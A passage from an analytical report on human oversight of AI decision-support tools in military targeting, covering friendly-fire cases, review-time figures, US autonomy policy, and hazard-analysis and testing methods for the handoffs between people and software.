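The Defense Science Board found three general shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems were also much less connected than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. The board accepted that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days,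 while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

The two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties amount to about one in 20,000, but if the nine missiles and the two aircraft were all the engagements, almost one in five was against a friendly aircraft. The board estimated that Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification would eventually kill someone.

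Automatic operation also had benefits. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles did any damage. It recommended more operator control, along with new software, displays and training, and safe return corridors for aircraft. The corridors would protect a pilot even if a crew trusted its screen completely. The board also warned that the data were often too limited to determine exact causes.

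### How much time each target gets

A Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a missile might have been coming. In a planned air campaign, commanders largely choose the pace. US forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war with Iran, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before Maven.

| Who is working | Time for each of 1,000 targets in a day |
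|---|---|
| One approving officer, without a break | 86 seconds |
| Five approving officers, without a break | About 7 minutes |
| 20 staff in two 12-hour shifts | About 14 person-minutes |
| 20 staff, without a break | About 29 person-minutes |
| 2,000 staff, without a break | 48 person-hours |

This is only an illustration, because planners prepare many targets weeks or years before a war and the real staffing in Iran is not public. But the table shows why adding analysts might not help. If every target has to go through one officer, that officer still has 86 seconds for each, however many people worked on the file.

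According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in its 2023 and 2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises to match the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier one, though the smaller figure comes from exercises and the larger from a real war.

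Cutting staff a hundredfold may reduce the amount of analysis by much less. Drew Cukor estimated that staff once spent 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest on gathering data. If that held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did the analysis of 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people with no data to gather could do a third as much. This is a rough calculation, because Cukor's estimate and the staffing figures describe different settings. The staffing comparison is also between an exercise and actual combat, and CSIS gives no error rate for either cell.

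Preparing targets in advance is the best answer to the time problem. If a proper check takes two hours, 20 people can check 1,000 targets in 100 hours each, or about two and a half weeks of eight-hour weekdays. Many headquarters have that long before a planned war. But the checks start going out of date as soon as they are done, and targets found after the fighting starts must be checked in whatever time is left.

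The most disputed figure on review time, about 20 seconds per target, comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software said to rate how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Citing six unnamed intelligence officers, he reported that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people and that a sample check had found it right about 90 percent of the time. The 20-second figure came from one officer, who described using the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

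One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. The officers also said that the military's threshold for counting someone as an operative worked as policy, because moving it changed how many people were marked, and a broad definition included police and civil defence workers.

The Israeli military denies this account and says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony to one journalist, so it remains an allegation, but it is specific enough that the military could rebut it by publishing review times.

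### The dispute over who decides

The Pentagon's position is that people make the decisions. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will make final decisions is the best-known version. In written testimony to a House committee in May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven's tools "amplify human judgment". The same passage reports a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption during the Iran campaign, and credits them with faster targeting. Palantir also says its software supports decisions that its customers make. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, is confident that a human is in the loop during strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

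Critics mostly accept that a person gives the final approval, but they object to what happens earlier. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call it a "flawed presumption" that a tool preserves human judgment merely because it shapes the use of force rather than carrying it out. They also expect people to hand over more of their reasoning as the tools improve, which would narrow oversight further without any change in the rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary even of the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the human role.

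Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, argues in a Military Times opinion article that it is a design failure to give a person no function except approving a machine's actions. His example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that often halted with obscure error messages until the operator pressed P to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to pressing P dozens or hundreds of times a day, including when the machine was delivering overdoses. The machine's bugs were component failures, but pressing P, the step that was supposed to catch them, had become the operators' default response. Six accidents followed, three of them fatal.

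The dispute reached Congress again on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), names decision-support systems and lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None is from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics think than of how Maven's users work.

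Staffs have always framed decisions, which weakens the critics' argument. A general in 1944 also chose from three plans that colonels had drawn up, and never saw the fourth. But the general could ask a colonel what had happened to the fourth plan, and the colonel would remember. Software can provide that information only if someone designed it to keep the rejected options, and a commander facing 1,000 targets a day can't ask about each one.

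Counting how often commanders reject or change the software's proposals could settle much of the argument over whether they are still making the decisions. If they do so fairly often, for reasons the software didn't supply, they are deciding. If they approve everything, the proposals may be excellent or the commanders may be approving them without judging them, and it takes an outside check to find out which. The Pentagon does not appear to have published rejection rates for Maven, so neither side can show that it is right.

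### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on how much a weapon may do by itself. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", and its central standard is that operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Arms Control Today* pointed out that neither version explains what levels are appropriate.

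Most decision support falls outside it because of its definitions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved is therefore at most semi-autonomous, since a person selected the target. The classification does not depend on how the coordinates got onto the officer's list.

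The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons mentions functions such as cueing and prioritising targets, so it may cover ranking software inside a missile battery but not similar software on a headquarters map. Even a covered system may not get close scrutiny, because the directive exempts some operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from its senior-level review. A Patriot defending a base could be exempt. The law of war and the Pentagon's AI principles, among other rules, apply to decision support whether or not the directive does.

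President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. His memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and requires yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult.

People disagree about how the Pentagon should revise its autonomous weapons directive. Senator Ruben Gallego, who fears a weaker directive, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any change that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces human judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software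 kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system, which would bring Maven's functions under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions within the present structure.

Congress may decide the directive's scope itself. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Another proposal would write parts of the directive into law, including some testing rules and a duty to report incidents, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is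 Up For Debate* notes that the proposal doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. Both chambers' committees reported their defence bills in June, but such provisions often change before a bill becomes law.

A wider scope would accomplish little if the standard stayed this vague. An officer who approves a strike after 86 seconds has exercised some human judgment, and the phrase "appropriate levels" does not settle whether it was enough. Other governments' wordings, collected in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, also do not specify how long a commander should spend or what to look at. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO wants "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in 2025 for "meaningful human control".

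### Conditions for real authority

Wei and Shu (2026) make a more specific proposal in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They argue that a person's presence in the chain proves little, and list four properties that the system itself should have. People must be able to contest an output, trace how it arose and escalate doubtful cases, and no output may trigger force by itself. They also want outputs to be interruptible. The paper is conceptual and tests nothing, but the cases can be checked against its conditions.

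Authorised staff can contest an output only if they can reject it without disrupting the workflow. The Patriot crew formally had this power, since they could have declined to fire. But if the symbol had been right, declining could have killed them, and they had no independent evidence to set against it. In a headquarters, the more likely result of refusing is delay. If an objection takes the approving officer ten minutes, about seven other targets wait or go unreviewed. A "hold" button that sends the doubtful target to a separate team would prevent most of that delay, provided there is such a team.

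Traceability means that staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped an output. In the Tornado case, it would have helped to know that the criteria for "anti-radiation missile" were generic, which made the match weak evidence. No one can study a rule in the minute before a possible impact, but someone could have read this one in the weeks before the war and asked why it covered missiles that Iraq did not have. Tracing is therefore most useful early, when people have time to study the results, and it needs to include thresholds as well as data.

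Wei and Shu would also transfer control of thresholds and escalation rules from the supplier to the state. This addresses a real risk that a supplier's update could change what a targeting staff sees without anyone in the military agreeing to it. But it doesn't return the decision to a commander, because a government engineer can change a number without the commander knowing, just as a contractor can. A stricter rule would require the commander to sign any change and would describe the change by its effects, for example that it adds 900 vehicles to the list and how many of those are likely to be wrong.

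Escalation sends ambiguous or high-stakes cases to a more senior person. It depends on that person being available, which was a problem for a battery with a relayed radio, and on that person acting, which the night officer at Kandahar did not do during the Uruzgan attack. The workload can be manageable. If 5 percent of 1,000 daily targets are escalated, a senior officer gets one about every 29 minutes. Recognising ambiguity is harder. The Tornado came up as a clean match, so a rule that escalates only low-confidence cases would have missed it. Escalating a random sample of high-confidence cases, and every case where an error would have grave consequences, would catch some of the cases that such a rule misses.

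The fourth condition, that no output may trigger force by itself, is appealing after the death of Lieutenant White, if Scharre's account is correct. It would not have saved the Tornado, which was shot down after a crew pressed the button. It also can't be absolute, because a crew under attack by dozens of missiles may have no time to confirm each shot. A military could instead limit when automatic fire is allowed, for instance only during a confirmed attack and never along a return corridor, and require a named officer to switch it on.

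Interrupting a strike is a separate problem. The commander needs to know the last moment at which stopping still works, and needs a channel that reaches the person or weapon in time. A stop button on a headquarters screen depends on that channel. People on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear the calls to cease fire.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways add two demands: a specific accountable person for each engagement, and careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The first is easy to meet but can backfire, because putting one officer's name on 1,000 strikes a day assigns blame without giving that officer any more time. The second takes far more staff time. With five stages, 1,000 targets a day need 5,000 reviews, and a staff of 20 working around the clock would have under six person-minutes for each. A force that took the requirement seriously would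 have to hire many more reviewers, start much earlier or strike fewer targets.

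## Finding interface hazards by analysis before a system is used

Extra reviewers catch errors one target at a time. During design, when a missing field is easy to add, engineers can also look for the handoffs that would produce such errors. Traditional safety analysis is of limited help with this because engineers developed it to find parts that break.

### Why counting broken parts is not enough

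In a fault tree, a standard tool of reliability engineering, analysts start with an accident, work down to the part failures that could cause it, and combine their probabilities. If an accident needs two independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per mission, the accident has a one-in-a-million chance per mission. The crane truck that reached the commander as a validated launcher would barely appear in such a tree, because no part had failed. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts, "none of which may have failed".

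The probability of an interface hazard is also hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a disk fails, but nobody has a rate for how often a planner takes "validated" to mean more than the analyst meant. The Pentagon assigns each hazard to a category on a risk matrix, and *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis on that matrix, warns that people overlook hazards nobody can quantify.

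Nagy and Miller, in their paper on certifying Navy weapons, multiply 31 causes of AI failure by at least 15 weapon functions and get 465 combinations to check. Each combination concerns a single function, so the checks leave out the 210 ways (15 × 14) that 15 functions can pass information to one another. They also write that the Navy has to check the code of any function it rates as critical, which is impractical for machine learning, but that adding a person to the function lowers the rating and removes the requirement. A recommendation tool could therefore get less scrutiny because an officer approves its output, while the officer trusts the tool because it passed certification.

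### Failure modes of a message

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. Analysts list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. King's College London's *Hazard Analysis* describes one version as a way to identify hazards caused by component failures, but analysts can also treat a message as the component.

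To find interface hazards before a system is used, analysts need the interface specification, which lists every message and field. For each field, they write down how it could be absent, corrupted, duplicated or delayed, what the receiver would then do, and how anyone would notice. They then rank the failures in a table, often by multiplying scores from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

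Suppose a target database sends a building's record to a recommendation tool. If the whole record is lost, the building is missing from the list and a planner may well ask why, so the scores might be 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. If only the date of the last photograph is lost, and the tool treats a blank date as current, the scores might be 5 × 3 × 4 = 60. These scores are guesses, but the exercise draws attention to records that arrive nearly complete.

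Analysts usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss accidents that result from several failures together. They also don't count a data field as a failure if it arrives exactly as specified, even if the receiver misreads it.

### Guide words

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find dangerous deviations in their plants. Analysts combine a standard guide word with something that flows, so "none" and "coolant" prompt them to ask what happens if the coolant stops. For an AI-DSS they need a diagram of the data flows and a list of suitable words. They apply every word to every flow and record the cause, the consequence and whatever would prevent it. Six words suit the building's record on its way from the database to the tool:

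- Missing: the record arrives without the note that the building is on the no-strike list.
- Late: a correction arrives after the planner has sent the target list to the commander.
- Stale: the record arrives on time but describes the building as it was seven years ago.
- Wrong unit: the tool reads a height in metres as feet. (Nagy and Miller imagine a navigation point labelled 1,500 feet that should say 1,500 metres, which puts it about a kilometre too low.)
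- Wrong recipient: an analyst's doubt goes to the imagery staff instead of the planner.
- More certain than warranted: "possible barracks" arrives as the code for a barracks.

*A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007), a thesis by an Australian air force officer, is the most detailed military application. Redmond modelled 11 systems in US ballistic missile defence and applied 13 guide words to the messages between them. One of the most useful is "subtle incorrect", for a wrong value that the receiver can't recognise as wrong. For each system, he recorded which faulty inputs would cause an accident or a faulty output, and a program joined these links into chains. In one chain, the airborne laser's sensors mislabel a target, the command centre passes on the label, and a destroyer's missile hits a friendly system.

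The program found 364 hazards. When Redmond added an imaginary launch-detection system without changing the other models, the program found 18 more. But he inferred the data from each system's general role, and many of the hazards were near-duplicates. The count therefore shows that the technique can produce a long list, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous missile defence was.

Redmond's technique also leaves out an important kind of failure. He uses "interface hazard" for a failure in one system that spreads to another, and "interoperability hazard" for cases where the receiver interprets a message differently from what the sender meant, though neither has failed. His example of the latter is one system that measures angles from true north and another from magnetic north. The crane truck belongs mostly in the second category, which his program did not search for.

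The Gettysburg shootdown involved several problems at once, so analysts also need to consider combinations of deviations. Ten inputs and ten guide words give 100 single deviations, 4,500 pairs and 120,000 triples, which is too many to discuss in a meeting. (Redmond gives 9,000 pairs and 720,000 triples because he counts each ordering separately.)

### Unsafe commands and the beliefs behind them

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from decisions instead of data. It has four steps, shown here for the same building.

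1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is the death of civilians, and the hazard is a protected building on the strike list.
2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what feedback comes back. The planner sets the tool's filters, and the tool returns a ranked list.
3. They take each command or other control action and ask when it would be unsafe: when someone omits it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Proposing a building is unsafe if it has become a school. Failing to propose a real missile launcher is unsafe too.
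4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and in particular what a person or program would have to believe wrongly. The planner may believe that the tool checks the age of records, while its developers believe that the database's owner does.

The analysis produces constraints on the design. For example, the tool must not rank a fixed target until a named person has checked a recent photograph.

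| Method | Question about the handoff | What analysts find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message FMEA | How can the date field fail? | A blank date that the tool treats as current | A date that arrives intact but records the last edit, not the last photograph |
| Guide words | What if the building's code is stale? | A seven-year-old code that ranks beside last week's | A doubt stored in an unlinked tool, because no data flow exists to review |
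| STPA | When is it unsafe to propose this building, and who would believe otherwise? | Two groups that each expect the other to check the record's age, and no route for a doubt to come back | A wrong unit or swapped digit, unless analysts also go through the fields |

This example makes all the methods look better than they are because its faults come from the strike on Minab. Analyses of past accidents also benefit from hindsight. *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013), for example, applies Leveson's accident model to the Tornado shootdown ten years after the event. Hazards that analysts found before anyone was hurt are better evidence that the methods work.

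### What published analyses have found

The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of STPA when it joined separately developed radars, interceptors and command software into one system. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains the procedure with a fictional interceptor. Its fire-control computer lets a launch station accept launch instructions if an operator gives the "weapons free" command and at least one track is active. Operators choose what makes a track inactive, such as a period without radar readings or a confirmed intercept. If an operator deselects every option, tracks never become inactive, and an accidental "weapons free" command would then enable a launch even with no missile to intercept.

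The same example has a timing hazard which, like the earlier hazard, involves no failed part. Crews test the system with a simulated interceptor. When a real one replaces it, the launch station takes a moment to report the change, and a test command sent during that delay could reach a live launcher.

Pereira and colleagues say that the real assessment identified risks from integration, but they don't say how many. According to Kim's lecture slides, which cite their paper, two people found so many flaws in three months that the agency delayed deployment by six months. The paper doesn't contain that story, so the story needs a better source.

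Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, examined an AI tool that supports managers at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation for space programmes. One language model flags negative passages in managers' weekly reports, and another looks for similar problems across customers and passes likely matches to a person. The analysts drew 13 control structures and found 155 ways a loss could occur, 69 of them through unsafe commands. They proposed more than 100 remedies. One hazard was that managers might leave bad news out of their reports, which testing the models would not reveal. The losses included excessive cost, so not all 155 concern safety.

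Reports on other applications focus more on the kinds of findings than on their number. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, says that an Army analysis of future helicopters and the systems around them identified missing interfaces and produced test cases. Mutuel stresses that success depends on the team and calls this kind of analysis "not a complete solution". *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI. One of its cases is a hospital warning tool that leaves the final decision to a clinician, much as an AI-DSS leaves it to a commander.

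*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) describes an extension for authority shift, in which analysts look for gaps, overlaps and transfers of authority between several decision-makers. Applying the method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

The evidence that STPA outperforms older methods is mixed. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari reports that STPA found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. But Sulaman, Beer and colleagues got similar results from FMEA and STPA on a collision-avoidance system (*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*). That system may involve fewer organisations and handoffs than a targeting chain, which would give STPA less opportunity to show an advantage. Nobody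 appears to have published a comparison on a military AI-DSS. A force with limited time could reasonably use STPA to find the dangerous decisions, then apply guide words to the data flows that feed them.

### Questions for each exchange between a person and an AI

Generic words such as "late" don't cover everything that can go wrong with a learned model. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose more specific questions for the design stage. ("Left shifting" means moving work earlier in a project.) Analysts draw the person's and the machine's activities in parallel lanes and examine each interaction, shown as an arrow between lanes. For each one, they apply general failure types, adapt them to the application, and trace causes upstream and effects downstream.

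Analysts first ask whether people will use the output as the designer intended. Then they ask six questions about the machine:

- Accuracy: how likely is an acceptable response to a given kind of input?
- Bias: do the unacceptable responses follow a persistent pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always get the same response?
- Stability: how much does a small change in the input alter the output?
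- Uncertainty: how does the system treat inputs of differing confidence, and how does it report its own?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually near the edge of the conditions it was designed for?

Their example is an invented tool that advises air traffic controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. It draws on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The tool's advice might keep changing, or the controller might not understand it in time. After a few such experiences, the controller might ignore the tool or, just as bad, accept its advice without understanding it.

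One remedy for unstable output is hysteresis, which makes a system slower to switch. A warning light might turn green only above 55 percent and red only below 45, instead of flickering around 50. Like averaging over video frames, this hides how close each decision was, so stabilizing the output can make the system report uncertainty less well.

Larwood and colleagues offer no measured evidence that their method works. They ran no trial, compared it with no other method and did not check whether different analysts would find the same failures. The questions are sensible, but most concern the model's behaviour more than the history of its data. A tool that ranks an outdated building record could do well on five of the six questions. The uncertainty question would expose the problem only if the analysts considered a record's age when judging how much confidence to place in it.

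### When operators' objections come too late

Finding a hazard helps only if someone can still change the design. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that military software often causes accidents because operators can't influence the design until it is nearly finished. He contrasts this explanation with two older theories.

According to normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and so tightly coupled that problems spread before people can intervene. These systems need central control because they are tightly coupled and local judgment because they are complex, and in this theory no organisation can fully provide both. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. They point to crews such as those of US nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, which have excellent safety records because they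 defer to expertise, learn from failures and let whoever is best placed to act take charge.

Ding objects that both theories focus on systems already in service. Under the "waterfall" model, contractors specify, design and build software in sequence, and operators test it near the end. The operators may then get confusing displays, how they will really use the system may go undiscovered, and known problems may be too expensive to fix. One of Ding's examples is the clock error behind the deaths at Dhahran.

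In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, pushed for the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. He recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The display still lacked this feature in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser Vincennes reported a climbing airliner as descending. Similarly, testers found before 2003 that the Patriot system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

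Ding also discusses the 2017 collision between the destroyer John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy had modernised the ship's steering controls without consulting its own human-factors experts, and afterwards crews overwhelmingly said they preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. As a contrasting success, Ding describes how the Air Force's planning software was fixed during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. A surge in flights overloaded the software, but its developers, who worked closely with users, made several fixes within 12 hours.

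The Vincennes and Tornado cases support Ding well, because in each somebody had identified the problem years earlier, and neither complexity nor poor training explains why it remained. Ding accepts that normal accident theory better fits the second fatal Patriot shootdown, where overlapping radars had produced a false missile track that would have been hard to foresee. The warning lost between watches on the Gettysburg looks more like an organisational failure. The cases can't show that waterfall projects have more accidents, because Ding doesn't compare accident rates across projects. Kabul was a single mission, and the software was not controlling weapons.

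Hazard analyses are harder to keep current when systems change quickly. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that take a decade to buy but carry AI models that must change within days or hours. An analysis that took three months would be out of date before anyone finished it. Pereira and colleagues handle changes by updating only the affected parts of the diagram and worksheets. This works for a new radar, but replacing a language model leaves the diagram unchanged, so analysts would have to treat every new model as a reason to revisit what its users believe about it.

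### Hazards that nobody imagines

One objection to all these methods is that analysts can list only the hazards they can imagine. Redmond largely concedes this, writing that an analysis of such a large system is unlikely to be complete. Pereira and colleagues, however, consider an assessment complete once analysts have examined every control action. This is much better than listing hazards without a system, but it ensures only that analysts have covered everything in the diagram.

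A diagram of a system's existing connections can leave out one that the system needs. In the case of the 2019 note about the school at Minab, the analyst's tool had no link to the official database, so a diagram copied from the list of existing messages would have had no arrow between them. Analysts might still have noticed the gap by asking what feedback the database's owner needed, and the Army's discovery of missing interfaces suggests that such questions work. But Kopeikin found new causes in a system that others had already analysed, so analysts should not assume that any list is complete.

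Two teams working separately can estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. If the teams search independently and all hazards are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten remain. In practice, some hazards are much easier to spot than others, and teams trained from the same handbook tend to overlook the same things. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Trials with real staff and seeded faults can expose some of the remaining hazards. Staffing one team with people who have used such systems in the field, as Jaffe had, also helps.

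## Testing whether information survives a handoff

Engineers can test a suspected interface hazard with a seeded fault, a known error placed in a system on purpose to see whether later stages catch it. The error might be an old date, a duplicate report or a note that contradicts the main finding. Most military testing has a different focus. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on how well the technology itself performs and neglected how it is integrated with its operators. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) adds that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

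| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format and meaning checks at one interface | A blank date, a wrong unit, a word that sender and receiver understand differently | Errors that build up over several handoffs |
| Seeded faults followed downstream | Which stage catches an old date and which passes it on | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Trials of the whole chain with real staff | What people do with a warning when they are short of time | Rare errors, because trials are short |
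| Monitoring in use | Changes since the last test, such as a new data feed without dates | Errors that were there from the start and look normal |

### Checks at one interface

A format check confirms that each message has the required fields and that their values are possible. It takes little enough computation to run on every message. But it would have accepted the record that listed the school at Minab as a naval base, because "naval base" is a valid code.

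Checking whether meaning survives takes more work. Testers can give a recommendation tool two records that differ only in the date of the last photograph, one from last week and one seven years old. If the tool ranks and displays both the same way, the date's meaning has been lost, even though the field arrived intact. Testers can also ask the analysts who press "validate" and the planners who receive the result what the word means.

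Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, look for this kind of loss around an AI model that answers narrow questions for other software. One program extracts facts from a document, another writes the question, and a third interprets the model's answer. The model can answer correctly and the software can still take the wrong action, so the paper proposes a check at each of three boundaries:

- Facts: do the extracted facts match the original record?
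- Question: does "yes" still mean what the next program takes it to mean? If a program treats "yes" as approval, it will do the opposite of what the policy requires when the question changes from "should we allow this?" to "should we refuse it?"
- Answer: does the answer belong to the current request, or to one from before the record changed?

In small trials on invented cases, each check stopped the tampering it was meant to catch, but the comparison with the original record also rejected some valid decisions. A targeting staff that used that comparison would need people to handle the false alarms.

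### Following a fault downstream

In a seeded-fault test, engineers copy the system, plant errors in the copy and keep a secret list of them. At each interface, they record whether the next person or program could still have noticed the error and whether they actually did. If the database link dropped a record's date, for example, the analyst who approved the record may have had no way to notice the error, so more training for analysts would not help.

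The three kinds of fault test different things. A record with an old date shows whether anyone considers its age. A duplicate report shows whether the fusion program counts one observation twice. A contradictory note, such as one that calls a command post a clinic, shows whether a summary keeps minority evidence and whether somebody has the job of resolving the contradiction. WARBENCH, described earlier, planted contradictions in the briefings it gave to language models, but it tested only one stage.

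In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues injected mistakes into the messages of AI agents in six multi-agent systems, which worked on tasks such as writing code and translating. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in teams with a hierarchy, and by 10.5 and 23.7 percent under two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge each other, or adding an inspector to review messages, recovered up to 96.4 percent of the errors.

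A second agent can often find a mistake in code or a translation by reading it carefully, but an outdated building record is well formed and was once true, so the agent needs a date or a second source to catch it. In the sepsis experiments, mutual review also did not reliably make teams of agents safer, so the benefit of review seems to depend on the task.

### A small test with numbers

The following trial is invented, and its measures are illustrative, not taken from a military standard. Twenty staff work through 400 target files over two days. Testers have planted one error in each of 40 of these files.

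| Seeded fault | Planted | Caught by software | Caught by staff before approval | Caught after approval | Never caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old date | 16 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Duplicate report | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Contradictory note | 12 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 16 |

The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that anyone catches, here 24 of 40, or 60 percent. Time to detection runs from when an error enters the chain until someone flags it, and it means little unless testers compare it with the time of the decision. Five of the 24 catches came after the commander had approved the target, so the rate that matters for preventing a wrong strike is 19 of 40, or 48 percent. Staff caught most of the contradictory notes, but these notes account for four of the five late catches.

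Staff could get a perfect catch rate by flagging every file, so testers also need the false-alarm rate. If staff flagged 36 of the 360 clean files, that rate is 10 percent.

To measure how well caveats survive, testers count the caveats in the source material and how many remain after each handoff. Suppose the files contain 60 caveats, of which 57 reach the recommendation tool, 33 reach the analysts and 30 reach the commander. Half survive overall, and 24 of the 30 lost caveats disappear between the tool and the analysts, where only 58 percent get through. If engineers raised that figure to 95 percent, about 49 of the 60 would reach the commander.

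A caveat on the commander's screen may still go unread. Mica Endsley's method for testing pilots' awareness would help detect this. Testers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask people what they know. They could ask a commander how old the evidence for the current target is.

Calibration also needs measuring at each interface. Suppose testers follow 100 claims whose truth they know, and 80 are true.

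| Where testers measure | Stated confidence | Share true | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the image model | 82% on average | 80% | 2 points |
| Output of the fusion program | 92% on average | 80% | 12 points |
| Commander's briefing | "Almost certain" (95–99%) | 80% | At least 15 points |

The image model's stated reliability is nearly correct, and the fusion program adds most of the overstatement. A calibration test on the image model alone would have missed this.

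The catch rate is more reliable when more errors are seeded. With 24 caught out of 40, the 95 percent confidence interval (by Wilson's formula, which suits small samples) runs from 45 to 74 percent. The intervals for each kind of fault are wider, at 51 to 90 percent for old dates and 9 to 53 percent for duplicates. The trial gives good reason to suspect that duplicates are harder to catch, but this should be checked in a second trial.

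| Seeded errors | Caught | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| 250 | 200 | 75–84% |

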